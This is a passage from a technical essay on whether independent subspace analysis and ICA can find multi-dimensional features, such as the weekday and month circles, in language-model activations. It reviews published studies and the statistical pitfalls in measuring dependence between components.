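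To remove this dependence before looking for blocks, they took differences between successive observations, fitted a linear model that predicts each difference from earlier ones, and kept only the part the model could not predict. They then used principal component analysis to reduce the 60 dimensions to 30, and applied ICA followed by clustering. As evidence of success, they show a picture of the matrix B, in which the large entries form blocks of the right sizes, and plots of the recovered shapes. They report no error score, so we can't compare the accuracy with the 0.58% for letters of known size.

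Taking one activation vector per document avoids dependence between successive positions but wastes data. The procedure of Póczos and colleagues would let a researcher use more of each text, but it removes only linear dependence on earlier positions, and the resulting blocks would describe the unpredictable part of the activations instead of the activations themselves.

### A direct method for image patches

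Natural images have no list of true blocks, but we know some of the ways they vary, so we can partly check the results. *Emergence of Phase- and Shift-Invariant Features by Decomposition of Natural Images* (Hyvärinen and Hoyer, 2000) used ISA to explain the behavior of complex cells, a type of neuron in the primary visual cortex. A simple cell responds to stripes or edges with a particular position, orientation and width, and ordinary ICA on small patches of photographs produces filters much like this. A complex cell also prefers a particular orientation and width, but it responds about equally whatever the phase of the stripes (whether a light or a dark stripe falls on a given point), and it tolerates small shifts.

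Their method doesn't run ICA first and group the components afterward. It looks for whole blocks directly, with the block size d fixed in advance. The model assumes that each block is round, so its density depends only on the pooled energy

e_m = Σ (w_iᵀz)², summed over the vectors w_i of block m.

Here z is a whitened patch, and the w_i have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. Under this orthogonality constraint, the log-likelihood of the data is

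log L = Σ_t Σ_m log p(e_m(t)),

where t runs over the patches. In general there is another term that contains the determinant of W, but it is zero for an orthogonal matrix.

One still has to choose the density p. Hyvärinen and Hoyer suggest log p(e) = −α√e + β in *Emergence of Topography and Complex Cell Properties from Natural Images*, where α is positive and β is a constant. Since √e_m is the length of the patch's projection onto block m, maximising the likelihood means minimising the average length, summed over the blocks. Whitening fixes the average squared length at d, so the average length can be small only if the length is usually close to zero and occasionally large. Maximising the likelihood therefore favours subspaces in which the data are sparse.

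Gradient ascent is a simple way to do the search. We move each w_i of block m a small step along −E[z y_i/√e_m], where y_i = w_iᵀz, then make all the vectors perpendicular and of length 1 again, and repeat. If d is 1, the fraction y_i/√e_m is the sign of y_i, and the method becomes ordinary ICA for sparse sources.

The circles from the earlier calculations show why this objective can group coordinates as well as rotate them. With two independent circles, each active on 1% of inputs, the blocks' average lengths add up to 0.28 if each block holds one circle. They add up to 0.36 if each block instead holds one coordinate from each circle, because both blocks are then nonzero whenever either circle is active. The correct planes therefore score better under the objective.

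The objective can also detect a circle active on half of all inputs (p = 0.5), which has an average length of 1, compared with 1.25 for two independent Gaussian coordinates. The two averages are equal at p = π/4, or about 0.79. Above this value the circle's average is greater, and the objective penalizes the correct plane. An always-active circle has the greatest average length that whitening allows, so finding it requires a different choice of p.

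Hyvärinen and Hoyer took patches of 16 × 16 pixels from random places in black-and-white photographs of animals, meadows and forests. They subtracted the average brightness of each patch, reduced the data to 160 dimensions by principal component analysis, and searched for 40 blocks of four dimensions. The four vectors in each block were striped patterns with about the same orientation and stripe width and nearby positions, but considerably different phases. The pooled energy of a block therefore behaved like a complex cell, depending on the orientation and width of the stripes but hardly on their phase, and only weakly on small shifts. Blocks of four dimensions tolerated shifts much better than blocks of two.

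The phase of a striped pattern is a circular feature. Suppose that two filters have the same orientation and stripe width but are a quarter of a cycle apart. A pattern of strength c and phase θ then produces the responses c cos θ and c sin θ. If we plot these responses as a point, its angle is the phase and its distance from the origin is the strength. When the stripes move, the point travels around a circle and the pooled energy stays at c².

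The procedure does not refer to phase, so it is encouraging that the blocks group filters in this way. Earlier methods had found similar invariances by training on successive patches from nearby locations, which more or less gives the algorithm examples of shifts. Hyvärinen and Hoyer chose every patch independently, so the information needed to learn these invariances must be present in still images.

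The procedure assumes that the blocks are round, sparse and four-dimensional. It would return 40 blocks of four even if the data consisted of 160 unrelated features, and it would leave the features within each block mixed together because the likelihood is the same for any choice of axes inside a block. A fixed block size is a serious restriction for a language model, where one feature may need one dimension and another three. A match with complex cells is also weak evidence that the 40 blocks are independent.

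### Overlapping neighborhoods

Dividing image filters into separate blocks is somewhat artificial, because orientation and position vary continuously. In *Topographic Independent Component Analysis*, Hyvärinen, Hoyer and Inki (2001) let the blocks overlap. They arrange the components on a grid and replace the pooled energy of a block with the local energy of the neighborhood around each component j, Σ_i h(i, j) y_i², where h(i, j) is large if components i and j are close on the grid. The method reduces to ordinary ICA if every neighborhood contains only one component, and to ISA if the neighborhoods are separate groups.

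On image patches, Hyvärinen and Hoyer used neighborhoods of 3 × 3 components on a grid whose opposite edges are joined. Neighboring filters had similar orientations, widths and positions but very different phases, so each neighborhood acted much like a complex cell. The grid shows which components depend on each other without using a cutoff to divide them into groups. This could help when a network's activations contain features without clear boundaries between them, though a researcher would still have to choose the grid's shape and the neighborhood size.

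The model allows only one kind of dependence between neighbors. In the simplest case, y_i = σz_i and y_j = σz_j, where z_i and z_j are independent variables with variance 1 and σ is a shared strength. The energy covariance is then

E[σ⁴] − (E[σ²])²,

which is the variance of σ² and can't be negative. Two components that switch on and off together fit this description, but the coordinates of an always-active circle, whose energies are negatively correlated, do not.

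Hyvärinen and colleagues also give a reason to use dependence during the search instead of only afterward. On images, ICA finds different components from different starting points because there are more plausible components than dimensions, perhaps infinitely many. A single run therefore returns an arbitrary selection. If it includes one filter but not the matching filter shifted by a quarter of a cycle, a later grouping step can't pair them. The same could happen with activation vectors under superposition, where the two-step procedure might find one direction of a feature and miss the others.

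### Transformers trained on five hidden processes

The remaining question is whether a network builds independent blocks at all. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained small transformers on artificial sequences built from known parts, or factors.

Five random processes run side by side. Three have three hidden states each and emit one of three symbols at every step. The other two each emit one of four symbols, and their states also take three numbers to describe, though these numbers are not ordinary probabilities. Each combination of five symbols is a single token, so there are 3³ × 4² = 432 tokens. The transformer learns to predict the next token from the token numbers alone, which don't indicate that each token combines five symbols.

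To predict well, the network has to track how likely each hidden state is given the tokens so far. In the three-state processes that Shai and colleagues used, all the states are equally likely at first. If the first token is 0, their probabilities become 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. A first token of 1 or 2 favors the second or third state in the same way, and each later token changes the probabilities again. The three probabilities sum to 1, so they vary in two dimensions, and their possible values form an intricate pattern inside a triangle.

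The network could represent these beliefs in two ways:

- **A joint representation** has a probability for every combination of states of the five processes. There are 3⁵ = 243 combinations, and since the probabilities sum to 1, the activations vary in 242 dimensions.
- **A factored representation** has a separate set of probabilities for each process, in its own subspace. This takes only 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions.

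If the processes are independent, the factored version loses no information, because the probability of any combination is the product of the separate probabilities. Each new token updates the five sets of probabilities separately, so this remains true throughout the sequence.

If the processes are independent, a factored representation consists of five independent two-dimensional blocks, as the ISA model requires. A joint representation also contains the separate probabilities, but it adds coordinates for products of probabilities from different processes. These products make the blocks dependent, so ISA would generally find one very large block.

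#### How many dimensions the networks used

The main network had four layers and activation vectors of length 120. The number of dimensions needed to account for 95% of the variance in the final layer's activations fell from about 100 before training to 11 after it. The factored prediction for this number is 10. The joint prediction is 135 rather than 242, because some of the 242 dimensions would carry very little variance. A linear regression on the activations also accurately recovered the beliefs about each of the five processes.

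On its own, this network is weak evidence of a preference for factoring, because a joint representation needs 242 dimensions and the network had only 120. But Shai and colleagues found much the same in networks with vectors of length 480, which had ample room for a joint representation. Longer sequences made no meaningful difference. The result was less sharp in recurrent networks, an older architecture that reads a sequence one step at a time. A small one needed about 10 dimensions, and one twice as wide needed about 16, still far fewer than a joint representation would need.

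#### Varying one factor at a time

A small number of dimensions doesn't show that each process has its own subspace. To find the subspaces, Shai and colleagues varied one process at a time:

1. Fix the symbol sequences of four processes and generate many sequences for the fifth.
2. Run the network on the resulting tokens and subtract the average activation vector. This removes the contribution of the four fixed processes.
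3. Repeat for many choices of the fixed sequences, pool the results, and take the axes of greatest variance as the subspace of the fifth process.

They then compared the subspaces in two ways. First, they counted the dimensions needed to explain 95% of the variance. The counts for the five processes added up to 14, while all the data together needed 12, so the subspaces shared few directions. Before training, the sum was far larger than the count for all the data together. This comparison can't establish orthogonality, although Shai and colleagues treat it as a test of that, because two lines only ten degrees apart also span two dimensions. Sharing few directions is enough for ISA, because whitening makes independent blocks perpendicular even if they weren't before.

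Their second comparison does measure angles, using the average squared cosine of the principal angles between two subspaces. This overlap is 0 if the subspaces are perpendicular and 1 if one contains the other. Training greatly reduced the overlap for all ten pairs of processes, but only for the first two axes of each, as we would expect if each process occupies a plane. Low overlap is expected in a large space, since two random planes in 120 dimensions have an average overlap of only 0.017. But the trained network mainly uses 12 dimensions, where random planes would have an average overlap of 0.17, so keeping five planes almost perpendicular there requires a specific arrangement.

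The separation begins at the network's input. After training, the table that assigns a vector to each token had about 12 dimensions of appreciable size, the number needed to represent the five symbols separately, with two dimensions for each three-symbol process and three for each four-symbol process.

#### When the processes are not independent

In a second experiment, the processes formed a chain in which each process's symbol changed the dynamics of the next. Beliefs about the hidden states can still be updated separately once the token is known, so a factored representation again loses no information. The trained network needed 10 dimensions to capture 95% of the variance, close to the 11 in the first experiment.

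The five sets of beliefs are no longer statistically independent, though, because the symbols of one process affect how the beliefs about the next one change. ISA's definition would place them in the same block if this dependence counted as strong enough. A network can therefore keep its features in separate subspaces even when their values depend on each other, and in such cases independence is too strict a criterion for finding those subspaces.

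A third experiment made the factored representation inaccurate. With probability ε, noise replaced the token with a random one, which connects the processes. Suppose there are two processes with two symbols each, and the network expects the symbol 0 from each with probability 0.9. With ε = 0.1, the pair (1, 1) has a 0.74 probability of being noise, while the less surprising pair (1, 0) has a probability of only 0.24. How much the first symbol reveals about the first process therefore depends on the second symbol, and updating each process separately cannot capture this.

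Shai and colleagues trained networks at eight noise levels, from ε = 0 to ε = 0.5. At every level, the activations first collapsed to about 10 dimensions within hundreds of training steps. They stayed close to 10 dimensions for noise up to ε = 0.05. With more noise, they later spread into additional dimensions, which improved the networks' predictions. Even at ε = 0.5, though, the distribution of variance remained closer to what the factored representation predicts than to what the joint one predicts.

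Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have a built-in bias toward factoring, even when this makes them less accurate. The order of events fits this conclusion but also has a more ordinary explanation. Learning each process separately probably improves prediction the most early on, while learning the connections between processes improves it only a little. A network that simply learned the most useful things first would therefore also pass through a factored stage.

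The variance counts could also miss connections between processes that a network represents in directions carrying less than 5% of the variance. Whitening would stretch these directions to the same variance as the others, and the five blocks might then merge. The result would depend on how many low-variance axes the researcher dropped before whitening.

#### Whether ISA could find these subspaces

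These experiments used knowledge of the processes to find every subspace. Varying one process requires control over the hidden symbols, and the regressions require the correct beliefs as targets. Shai and colleagues did not run ISA on the activations, and they note that finding such subspaces without supervision will require new tools.

We can calculate the statistics ISA would use for one of the three-state processes, assuming that the activations represent its beliefs linearly. Relabeling the three states leaves the process unchanged, so the cloud of beliefs has threefold symmetry. This symmetry makes the kurtosis the same in every direction in the plane, because the angular wave with k = 3 is odd and drops out of the fourth moment. After three symbols, the excess kurtosis is about −0.7 and the energy correlation between any two perpendicular axes is about −0.2. With 10,000 sequences, the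 sampling noise in this correlation would be about 0.01.

The two-step procedure should therefore detect these planes if the grouping uses absolute values. Hyvärinen and Hoyer's version with a sparse density would probably miss them, because the processes are always active and their whitened beliefs are longer on average than a Gaussian pair. The beliefs also take up only ten of the space's 120 dimensions, so the experiments don't test networks with more features than dimensions.

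## Dependence measured between ICA components of trained models

Researchers know which subspaces to look for in a transformer trained on five artificial processes, but not in a model trained on ordinary text. Several groups have run ICA on models trained on ordinary text, mostly to see whether individual components have a meaning. Only a few have looked at how the components depend on each other, and the clearest measurements come from word embeddings.

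### Word embeddings

Oyama and colleagues trained 300-dimensional vectors for 253,854 words with skip-gram, a method that learns to predict which words appear near each other. They whitened the vectors, ran FastICA and calculated E[y_i²y_j²] for every pair of components. The ordinary correlations were all zero, as whitening guarantees, but the energy covariances, E[y_i²y_j²] − 1, varied widely:

| Top words of one component | Top words of the other | Energy covariance |
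|---|---|---|
| blood, organs, liver | disorder, mental, symptoms | 1.12 |
| greek, athens | goddess, gods, deity | 1.00 |
| rabbi, talmud, torah | judah, israelites, yahweh | 0.98 |
| dishes, sauce, fried | beer, ale, brewing | 0.93 |
| dishes, sauce, fried | statesman, astronomer, philosopher | −0.01 |
| cpu, microprocessor | population, median, residing | −0.02 |

Energy covariances near 1 are too large to be sampling noise. For n independent samples of two independent components with fourth moments m₁ and m₂, the standard error of the energy covariance is √((m₁m₂ − 1)/n). Even if both fourth moments were 100, the standard error here would be about 0.2. The large values also aren't due to a handful of extreme words. The DNA and acid components have an energy covariance of 1.32, and the six words that contribute most account for only about 5% of it.

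Components that are more dependent on each other also tend to be closer in meaning. For each of 100 components, Oyama and colleagues took the component with the highest dependence on it and another from the 30% with the lowest, and asked GPT-4o mini which was more closely related to it, judging by their top words. The model chose the more dependent component in 69% of comparisons and the other in 27%. When they used the fifth most dependent component instead of the first, the figures were 56.5% and 40.5%.

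To show the whole structure, they built a maximum spanning tree from the 150 components with the most consistent top words. A maximum spanning tree is the set of links that connects all the components without loops and has the largest total dependence. They then used spectral clustering to divide the tree into ten clusters. One cluster includes components for licenses, Windows and processors, and another includes components for spacecraft, aircraft and ships.

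These clusters look like topics, which are different from multi-dimensional features. A spanning tree links every component to the rest even if some are independent, and it uses only 149 of the 11,175 possible pairs. Oyama and colleagues did not test whether the clusters were independent of each other. They tested whether the clusters were useful by averaging the components in each one and checking how well the shortened vectors predicted human judgments of word similarity. With five clusters, the rank correlation was 0.13, compared with 0.08 for random clusters. With 100 clusters, the gap was smaller, at 0.31 compared with 0.29. But averaging suits components that mean nearly the same thing. It would lose a circular feature, because averaging the circle's two coordinates leaves only a single direction.

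The statistic also counts every word once, so "ribose" has as much weight as "the". In running text, where common words make up most of the data, the same components could have quite different energy covariances.

### ICA on the activations of language models

The most thorough ICA study of language models so far is *ICA Lens*, by Sida Liu and Feijiang Han. They took one million activation vectors from each layer of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, at random positions in about 10,000 documents. Before centering and whitening, they divided each vector by its length, which they call row normalization, because a few tokens have extremely long activation vectors that would otherwise have a large influence on the fit.

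Row normalization made FastICA much more reliable. Liu and Han first accepted a layer only if the direction of every component had practically stopped changing. Of the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small, 2 passed with raw vectors and 8 with row-normalized ones. They then relaxed the rule to require this of only 95% of the components, which allows up to 38 components to still be changing in a layer with 768. Under the relaxed rule, the counts rose to 6 and 10. The improvement from 2 layers to 10 comes partly from row normalization and partly from the more lenient rule.

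Liu and Han next asked whether people could interpret the components. They sampled 50 converged components from each model. An expert proposed a label for each component and then tested it on new sentences. For example, one GPT-2 component scored 21.5 at a word in a sentence about video-game tactics and only 0.2 in a similar sentence about dinner. The experts labeled 127 of the 150 components with high confidence and found 8 unclear. The most common types were single words (54 components) and short phrases (33).

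A second expert checked the 127 confident labels and found 121 supported and 6 partly supported. But this expert knew each label when testing it, and the audit had no comparison group of SAE features or random directions. The audit is therefore good evidence that people can usually describe ICA components, but it doesn't show whether they are easier to describe than other directions.

Two standard tests for SAEs were used to compare them with ICA. In the first, sparse probing, a classifier must recognize a category such as world news from only the k components that best distinguish it. ICA did about as well as publicly available SAEs and consistently better than principal component analysis. The second test removes the N components most associated with a category, then measures how much this disrupts the classifier for that category and the classifiers for the others. ICA did better than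 the SAEs for small and medium N, but the SAEs caught up with or overtook it as N grew.

The *ICA Lens* project page attributes the change to the small number of ICA components. The test treats the positive and negative sides of a component separately, so a GPT-2 layer has at most 1,536 sides. Removing 500 of these sides eliminates about a third of them, compared with about 3% of the features in an SAE with 16,000 features. Liu and Han also warn that this test is sensitive to its settings.

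They list the small number of components as the method's main limitation. For ISA, a more important gap is that they report no measure of dependence between components. Their examples suggest that some components are dependent. In layer 9 of Qwen, two of the five strongest components at the word "bank" are labeled "Early Document". At a later "bank" in the same paragraph, two of the top five are labeled "Repetition". Either pair could belong to a larger block, though two components can also get the same short label for different reasons.

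Musil and Mareček (2024), in *Transforming Hidden States into Binary Semantic Features*, came closer to measuring dependence in a language model. They had Llama 3 generate text until they had a vocabulary of 250,000 words, and recorded the model's activation vector for each word in the prompt "The meaning of the word". After reducing the vectors to 512 or 1,024 dimensions, they ran FastICA and used a threshold to turn each component into a yes/no feature. They linked two components if more than a set number of words had both features. For example, a component for musical instruments shared "opera" with one for film and "quartet" with one for numbers.

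A count of shared words is hard to interpret without knowing how many to expect by chance. If two independent features each apply to 1% of 250,000 words, they share 25 words on average. If each applies to 5%, they share 625. Counting shared words can therefore link common features even when they are independent. An energy correlation avoids this problem because it subtracts the value expected under independence.

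Musil and Mareček also note that ICA components of word embeddings are almost always one-sided, a result from their earlier *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings* (2022). Words at one end of a component share a meaning, while the other end has no clear meaning. This seems to count against circles, whose coordinates are positive and negative equally often, but it is compatible with cones. For the weekday cone that is active on 10% of inputs, each of the three components that ICA would choose is about −0.2 when the cone is inactive and extends further in the positive direction, with a range of −1.9 to 5.4.

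### Why earlier ICA baselines looked worse

Before 2026, researchers in this field mostly used ICA as a baseline for SAEs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham and colleagues had GPT-4 describe 150 directions from each of several methods, and scored how well the descriptions predicted the activations. SAE directions scored far better overall, but their advantage shrank with depth. They were comparable to ICA in layer 4 and hardly better than the baselines in the final layer. An earlier post, *Autointerpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives*, reported that ICA directions did no better than single neurons.

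One possible reason is a lack of data. In the comments on *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions in Language Models*, a post that links to the paper, one of the researchers wrote that they had found no working GPU version of FastICA. They had used 10 to 50 times less data than for the autoencoders as a result, and the researcher thought ICA might do better with more. In the same comment, the researcher suggested that ICA can't learn rare features because it has too few components. It can't learn all of them, but rarity makes a feature easier for ICA to find because rare features have high kurtosis.

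Data alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Cunningham and colleagues used about four million activation vectors from the residual stream, the main pathway between a transformer's layers, while Liu and Han used only one million per layer. Poor convergence is a more plausible explanation. Liu and Han blame the standard implementation, and their own fits to raw vectors mostly failed the strict test. The studies may also disagree less than they seem to, because they measured different things. Liu and Han did not repeat the automated scoring from 2023, so we don't know whether their components would have beaten the SAEs on it. Barez and colleagues leave open whether ICA is just a simple baseline or a method with much room for improvement.

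### A scale shared by all components

Many of the energy correlations in a language model could be above zero even if the components did not form blocks, because activation vectors differ in length, and a longer vector tends to have larger values on all its components.

This is the shared strength from topographic ICA, but it scales all the components instead of a small neighborhood. Let y_i = s z_i for every component i, where the z_i are independent with variance 1. The positive scale s varies from token to token, independently of the z_i, with E[s²] = 1. As before, the energy covariance of every pair is the variance of s², which is E[s⁴] − 1. If s² is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, this is 0.25.

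The energy correlation depends on the shape of the components as well. If each z_i has fourth moment m, it is

(E[s⁴] − 1)/(m E[s⁴] − 1).

With the same two scales, this gives 0.09 for Gaussian components, where m = 3. The 50 components that Liu and Han sampled from GPT-2 Small have a median excess kurtosis of about 23.5, which corresponds to m = 26.5 and an energy correlation of only 0.008. As the scale becomes more variable, the formula approaches 1/m. For Gaussian components the limit is 1/3, the same value as for a rare circle. Their energy correlation already reaches 0.33 if one token in a thousand has a vector 20 times as long as the others and the long vectors point in random directions.

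Under ISA's definition, this dependence is real and all the components belong in one block. But that grouping doesn't help a researcher who wants to know which components represent the same thing.

Oyama and colleagues did not normalize the vectors before calculating their statistic, so a shared scale could have raised their values. It can't be the main explanation, because a scale that affected all components equally would raise every pair by the same amount, and the component for dishes has an energy covariance of 0.93 with beer but −0.01 with statesmen. The component for international organizations is weaker evidence against a shared scale. Its energy covariance is 0.07 even with the component closest to independence from it, so it depends at least slightly on every other component.

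### Dependence created by normalization

Row normalization removes differences in length, but it also makes the squared coordinates of each vector add up to a constant. If one squared coordinate is larger, the others must be smaller on average.

The simplest case is a set of vectors that spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, with radius √d so that every coordinate has variance 1. As for any round distribution, E[y_i⁴] = 3E[y_i²y_j²]. The energies always sum to d, and squaring this sum and averaging gives

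d² = d E[y_i⁴] + d(d − 1) E[y_i²y_j²] = d(d + 2) E[y_i²y_j²].

So E[y_i²y_j²] = d/(d + 2), the energy covariance is −2/(d + 2), and the energy correlation is −1/(d − 1). For d = 768, the covariance and correlation are −0.0026 and −0.0013, which would hardly matter.

Real activation vectors aren't spread evenly across directions, which can make the effect larger. If ten equally strong directions accounted for almost all of a vector's length, the energy correlation between any two of them would be about −0.11. Whitening would not remove this dependence, because it only rescales and rotates the data after normalization.

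A strong feature can have a similar effect on every other component. Suppose a feature is active on 1% of inputs and doubles the squared length of the vector on those inputs. Normalization then halves the energy of every other component there. The feature's energy covariance with each of them is about −0.5, even if they were independent before normalization. The energy correlation is −0.035 with a Gaussian component and −0.005 with another feature that is active on 1% of inputs.

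A shared scale raises energy correlations and normalization usually lowers them, so it makes sense to compute them on both raw and normalized data. If two components have a clearly positive energy correlation in both, neither effect is a likely explanation.

### Dependence left by imperfect ICA

ICA itself can leave some dependence behind. Suppose two independent sources have excess kurtosis κ₁ and κ₂, and ICA returns axes that are off by an angle ε in their plane. Multiplying out the energies gives

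energy covariance = (κ₁ + κ₂) cos²ε sin²ε.

For two line features with an excess kurtosis of 97, an error of only 5 degrees produces an energy covariance of 1.46, which is higher than the covariance Oyama and colleagues found between DNA and acids. The same error produces an energy correlation of 0.015, which is another reason to prefer energy correlation to energy covariance.

If ICA has not separated the features at all and ε is 45 degrees, the energy correlation is 0.96, so the pair looks like an extremely strong block. This matters for components that Liu and Han's lenient rule accepts before they converge. Liu and Han mark these as unstable, and a grouping step should leave them out or run FastICA for longer. A plot also helps distinguish such a pair from a real block, since it would show a diagonal cross instead of a ring.

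### Testing 294,528 pairs

A layer with 768 components has 294,528 pairs. If all of them were independent and we tested each at the usual 5% level, about 14,700 would look dependent by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of pairs to keep the chance of any false positive below 5%. This raises the cutoff from 2 to about 5.2 standard errors. With a million independent vectors, that cutoff corresponds to an energy correlation of 0.0052.

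But a million vectors from 10,000 documents are not independent, because the 100 or so vectors from each document often share a topic and style. In the worst case, the sample is equivalent to only 10,000 independent vectors, and the cutoff is 0.052. The normal approximation behind these cutoffs also fails for rare features, where one or two coincidences can produce a large value.

A shuffle test avoids the approximation. It shuffles each component's values across tokens separately, which breaks the link between components, and then recalculates all the correlations. We record the largest absolute correlation from each shuffle and set the cutoff for the real data at the level that only 5% of shuffles exceed. This accounts for the number of pairs automatically.

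What the result means depends on which tokens can exchange values:

| Where the values move | What the shuffle preserves | What a higher value in the real data suggests |
|---|---|---|
| To other documents, keeping each document's values together | The distribution of each component | Some kind of dependence |
| To other tokens in the same document | Also the topics of each document | A link that is more specific than a shared topic |
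| To tokens with vectors of similar length | Also the shared scale | A link that differences in length don't explain |

The length in the last row should exclude the two components being compared. Otherwise, a large value on either component would make the vector longer, and the shuffle would preserve part of the dependence it is meant to remove.

These shuffles take the ICA components as given. To include errors from ICA itself, we can shuffle every component across documents, mix the shuffled components with the original matrix A, and rerun the procedure from whitening onward. The new data have almost no real dependence between components, so nearly any block of two or more dimensions that the procedure finds is false. We can use the number and size of these false blocks to judge how far to trust the blocks in the real data.

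As in the test of whole blocks, the size of the dependence matters more than its statistical significance. A researcher looking for rare circles should check which pairs have a dependence near 1/3, or about 0.17 if the feature is a cone active on 10% of inputs.

### Which steps researchers have tried

No published study appears to have run the complete ISA procedure on a language model's activations, from ICA to the final test on fresh data. Barez and colleagues discuss ICA in their survey but don't mention ISA.

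Researchers have tried most of the steps separately. Liu and Han showed that whitening and FastICA can work on activations from three families of language models. Oyama and colleagues measured dependence and clustered the components, but only for word embeddings. Musil and Mareček linked components of Llama 3 by shared words without correcting for chance. Engels and colleagues grouped directions and then tested whether the groups were irreducible, but they started from SAE directions instead of ICA components. A method in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) merges subspaces whose mutual information stays high, which resembles the final merging step of ISA. However, it initially finds the subspaces from distances between neighboring vectors.

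The missing measurement would take little compute. Liu and Han have released their fitted ICA components, so computing the energy correlations for a layer of GPT-2 Small requires only one large matrix product. For a million vectors, this is about 6 × 10¹¹ multiplications, or about a second on a modern GPU. Testing whole blocks with HSIC takes more time and memory, but using one vector from each of the 10,000 documents would keep it manageable.

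## Circular features in language models and whether the models use them

Even a strong energy correlation between two components can't show that a language model uses them together. The weekday circle is a good case for studying the difference between correlation and use, because several groups have altered it in a running model and recorded how the model's answers changed.

### Clustering SAE directions

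Engels and colleagues started from how a sparse autoencoder (SAE) represents a circle. Each SAE direction can only add a positive amount to the reconstruction, and the sparsity penalty discourages using many directions at once. An SAE with enough directions therefore spreads them around the circle, so a few neighboring directions can reconstruct any point. In a toy experiment, an SAE with two directions had to use both for every point, while one with ten spread them around the circle and used only a few for each point.

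Neighboring directions on a circle have a high cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between them). Opposite directions don't, but a chain of neighbors connects them. The method has three steps:

1. Cluster the SAE directions by cosine similarity.
2. For each cluster, rebuild the activation vectors using only that cluster's directions, and skip inputs on which none of them is active.
3. Compute the principal components of the rebuilt vectors and look for irreducible shapes, by eye or with a numerical test.

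Engels and colleagues used spectral clustering to divide about 25,000 SAE directions from layer 7 of GPT-2 Small into 1,000 clusters, and inspected about half of the clusters. The SAE for layer 8 of Mistral 7B had 65,536 directions, too many for spectral clustering, so they linked each direction to its two nearest neighbors, deleted links with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and treated each connected group as a cluster.

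The cutoff affects which circles the method can find. Seven evenly spaced directions in a plane each have a cosine similarity of 0.62 with their neighbors, but with five directions the similarity is only 0.31, so a cutoff of 0.5 would break up a circle of five. In practice, the directions may share an "intensity" component, which raises their similarity. The weekday cluster in Mistral stayed intact over a middle range of cutoffs. Below this range all the directions merged, and above it they all separated.

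In GPT-2, the method found weekdays, months and years of the 20th century, each in order around a circle. In Mistral, it found weekdays and months, with "winter" between December and January. Engels and colleagues inspected about 2,000 of Mistral's 2,700 clusters and found no other clearly irreducible feature that they could interpret. They don't know whether such features are rare, whether they have more than two dimensions, or whether the clustering missed them.

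### Scoring the clusters

To rank GPT-2's clusters, Engels and colleagues projected each cluster onto up to four planes, formed by successive pairs of principal components, and averaged the separability and mixture indices across the planes. For the separability index, they rotated the projected points through 1,000 angles, estimated the mutual information between the axes from counts in a 40 × 40 grid, and kept the lowest value. For the mixture index, they used gradient descent to find the thin band containing the most points.

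A circular feature should have high separability and a low mixture index. Engels and colleagues plot these values without listing them, but they do report ranks. When they ranked 1,000 clusters by separability × (1 − mixture index), weekdays came 9th, years 15th and months 28th. Another way of combining the two indices put weekdays 8th and years 12th, but months only 105th.

These ranks are good enough to narrow a search, but the separability estimate can be too high for clusters that are rarely active. With few points, chance leaves most grid cells empty, which looks like dependence. By my calculation, 1,000 points from two independent Gaussian variables would have an estimated mutual information of about 0.5 nats on this grid, though the true value is zero. Averaging over planes lowers the scores of circles, because a circle usually appears in only one plane.

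### Replacing one day with another

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles by giving the models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They used all 49 combinations of seven days and seven intervals, and all 144 combinations for months.

| Model | Weekdays correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

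Random guessing would get 7 weekday questions and 12 month questions right on average. GPT-2 has both circles but can't do either task, so finding a circle in a model is no evidence that the model can calculate with it.

The interventions on Mistral and Llama changed the activation vector at the word for the starting day. Engels and colleagues first reduced the vectors to their top five principal components and fitted a linear map, called a circular probe, that sends each day to its place on a circle. They then replaced the vector x with

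x* = x̄ + WᵀP⁺(c′ − PWx̄),

where x̄ is the average over all prompts, the rows of W are the five principal directions, P is the probe, P⁺ is its pseudoinverse, and c′ is the new day's point on the circle. The new vector keeps no information about the original day. It contains only the average and a position on the circle.

They tried each of the other days or months as the replacement, which gave 294 weekday and 1,584 month interventions. They measured success by subtracting the model's score (logit) for the answer that fits the new day or month from its score for the original answer. A negative value means that the new answer now scores higher.

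In early layers, changing the circle worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation vector with one from a prompt about the new day, and usually better than replacing only the five principal components. The second comparison is a little unfair, because replacing only the components left the rest of the original vector, including any other traces of the old day. The effect disappeared after layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the starting day to the last position in the prompt.

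Intervening in the plane from the SAE cluster also worked. At layer 8 of Mistral, it gave an average score difference of −2.01, compared with −2.58 for a probe fitted to the weekday prompts. When Engels and colleagues used the layer 8 directions at layer 6, the SAE plane still gave −2.32, but the fitted probe had no effect in the desired direction (0.029). A plane found without weekday labels can therefore be more robust than one fitted to the task, which is encouraging for ISA.

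These results show that the plane can give later layers the day named in the prompt. They don't show that later layers add days by rotating a point around the circle, because any seven distinguishable points could carry the same information. In an experiment that better tests whether Mistral uses both dimensions, Engels and colleagues placed the activation at many angles and at distances from the center of up to twice the circle's radius. Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle, which is determined by both coordinates together.

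### Circles in the statistics of text

A circle can form in a model's representations even if the model doesn't use it for arithmetic. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that how often two months appear near each other in text depends mostly on the time between them. They proved that this symmetry arranges the months in a closed loop in word embeddings. The loop survived at moderate embedding dimensions even after they removed every sentence containing two months, because different months also appear with the same seasonal words. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) proved a more general version of this result in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* and recovered the month circle from the symmetry of a 12-step cycle.

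Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found the circle of months without using a language model. They recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in each of about 1.6 million chunks of Wikipedia text. The data columns for the twelve months formed a circle in their first two principal components. An autoencoder trained to compress these word lists also learned a circle, although it was not trained to add months.

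### Adding months in base ten

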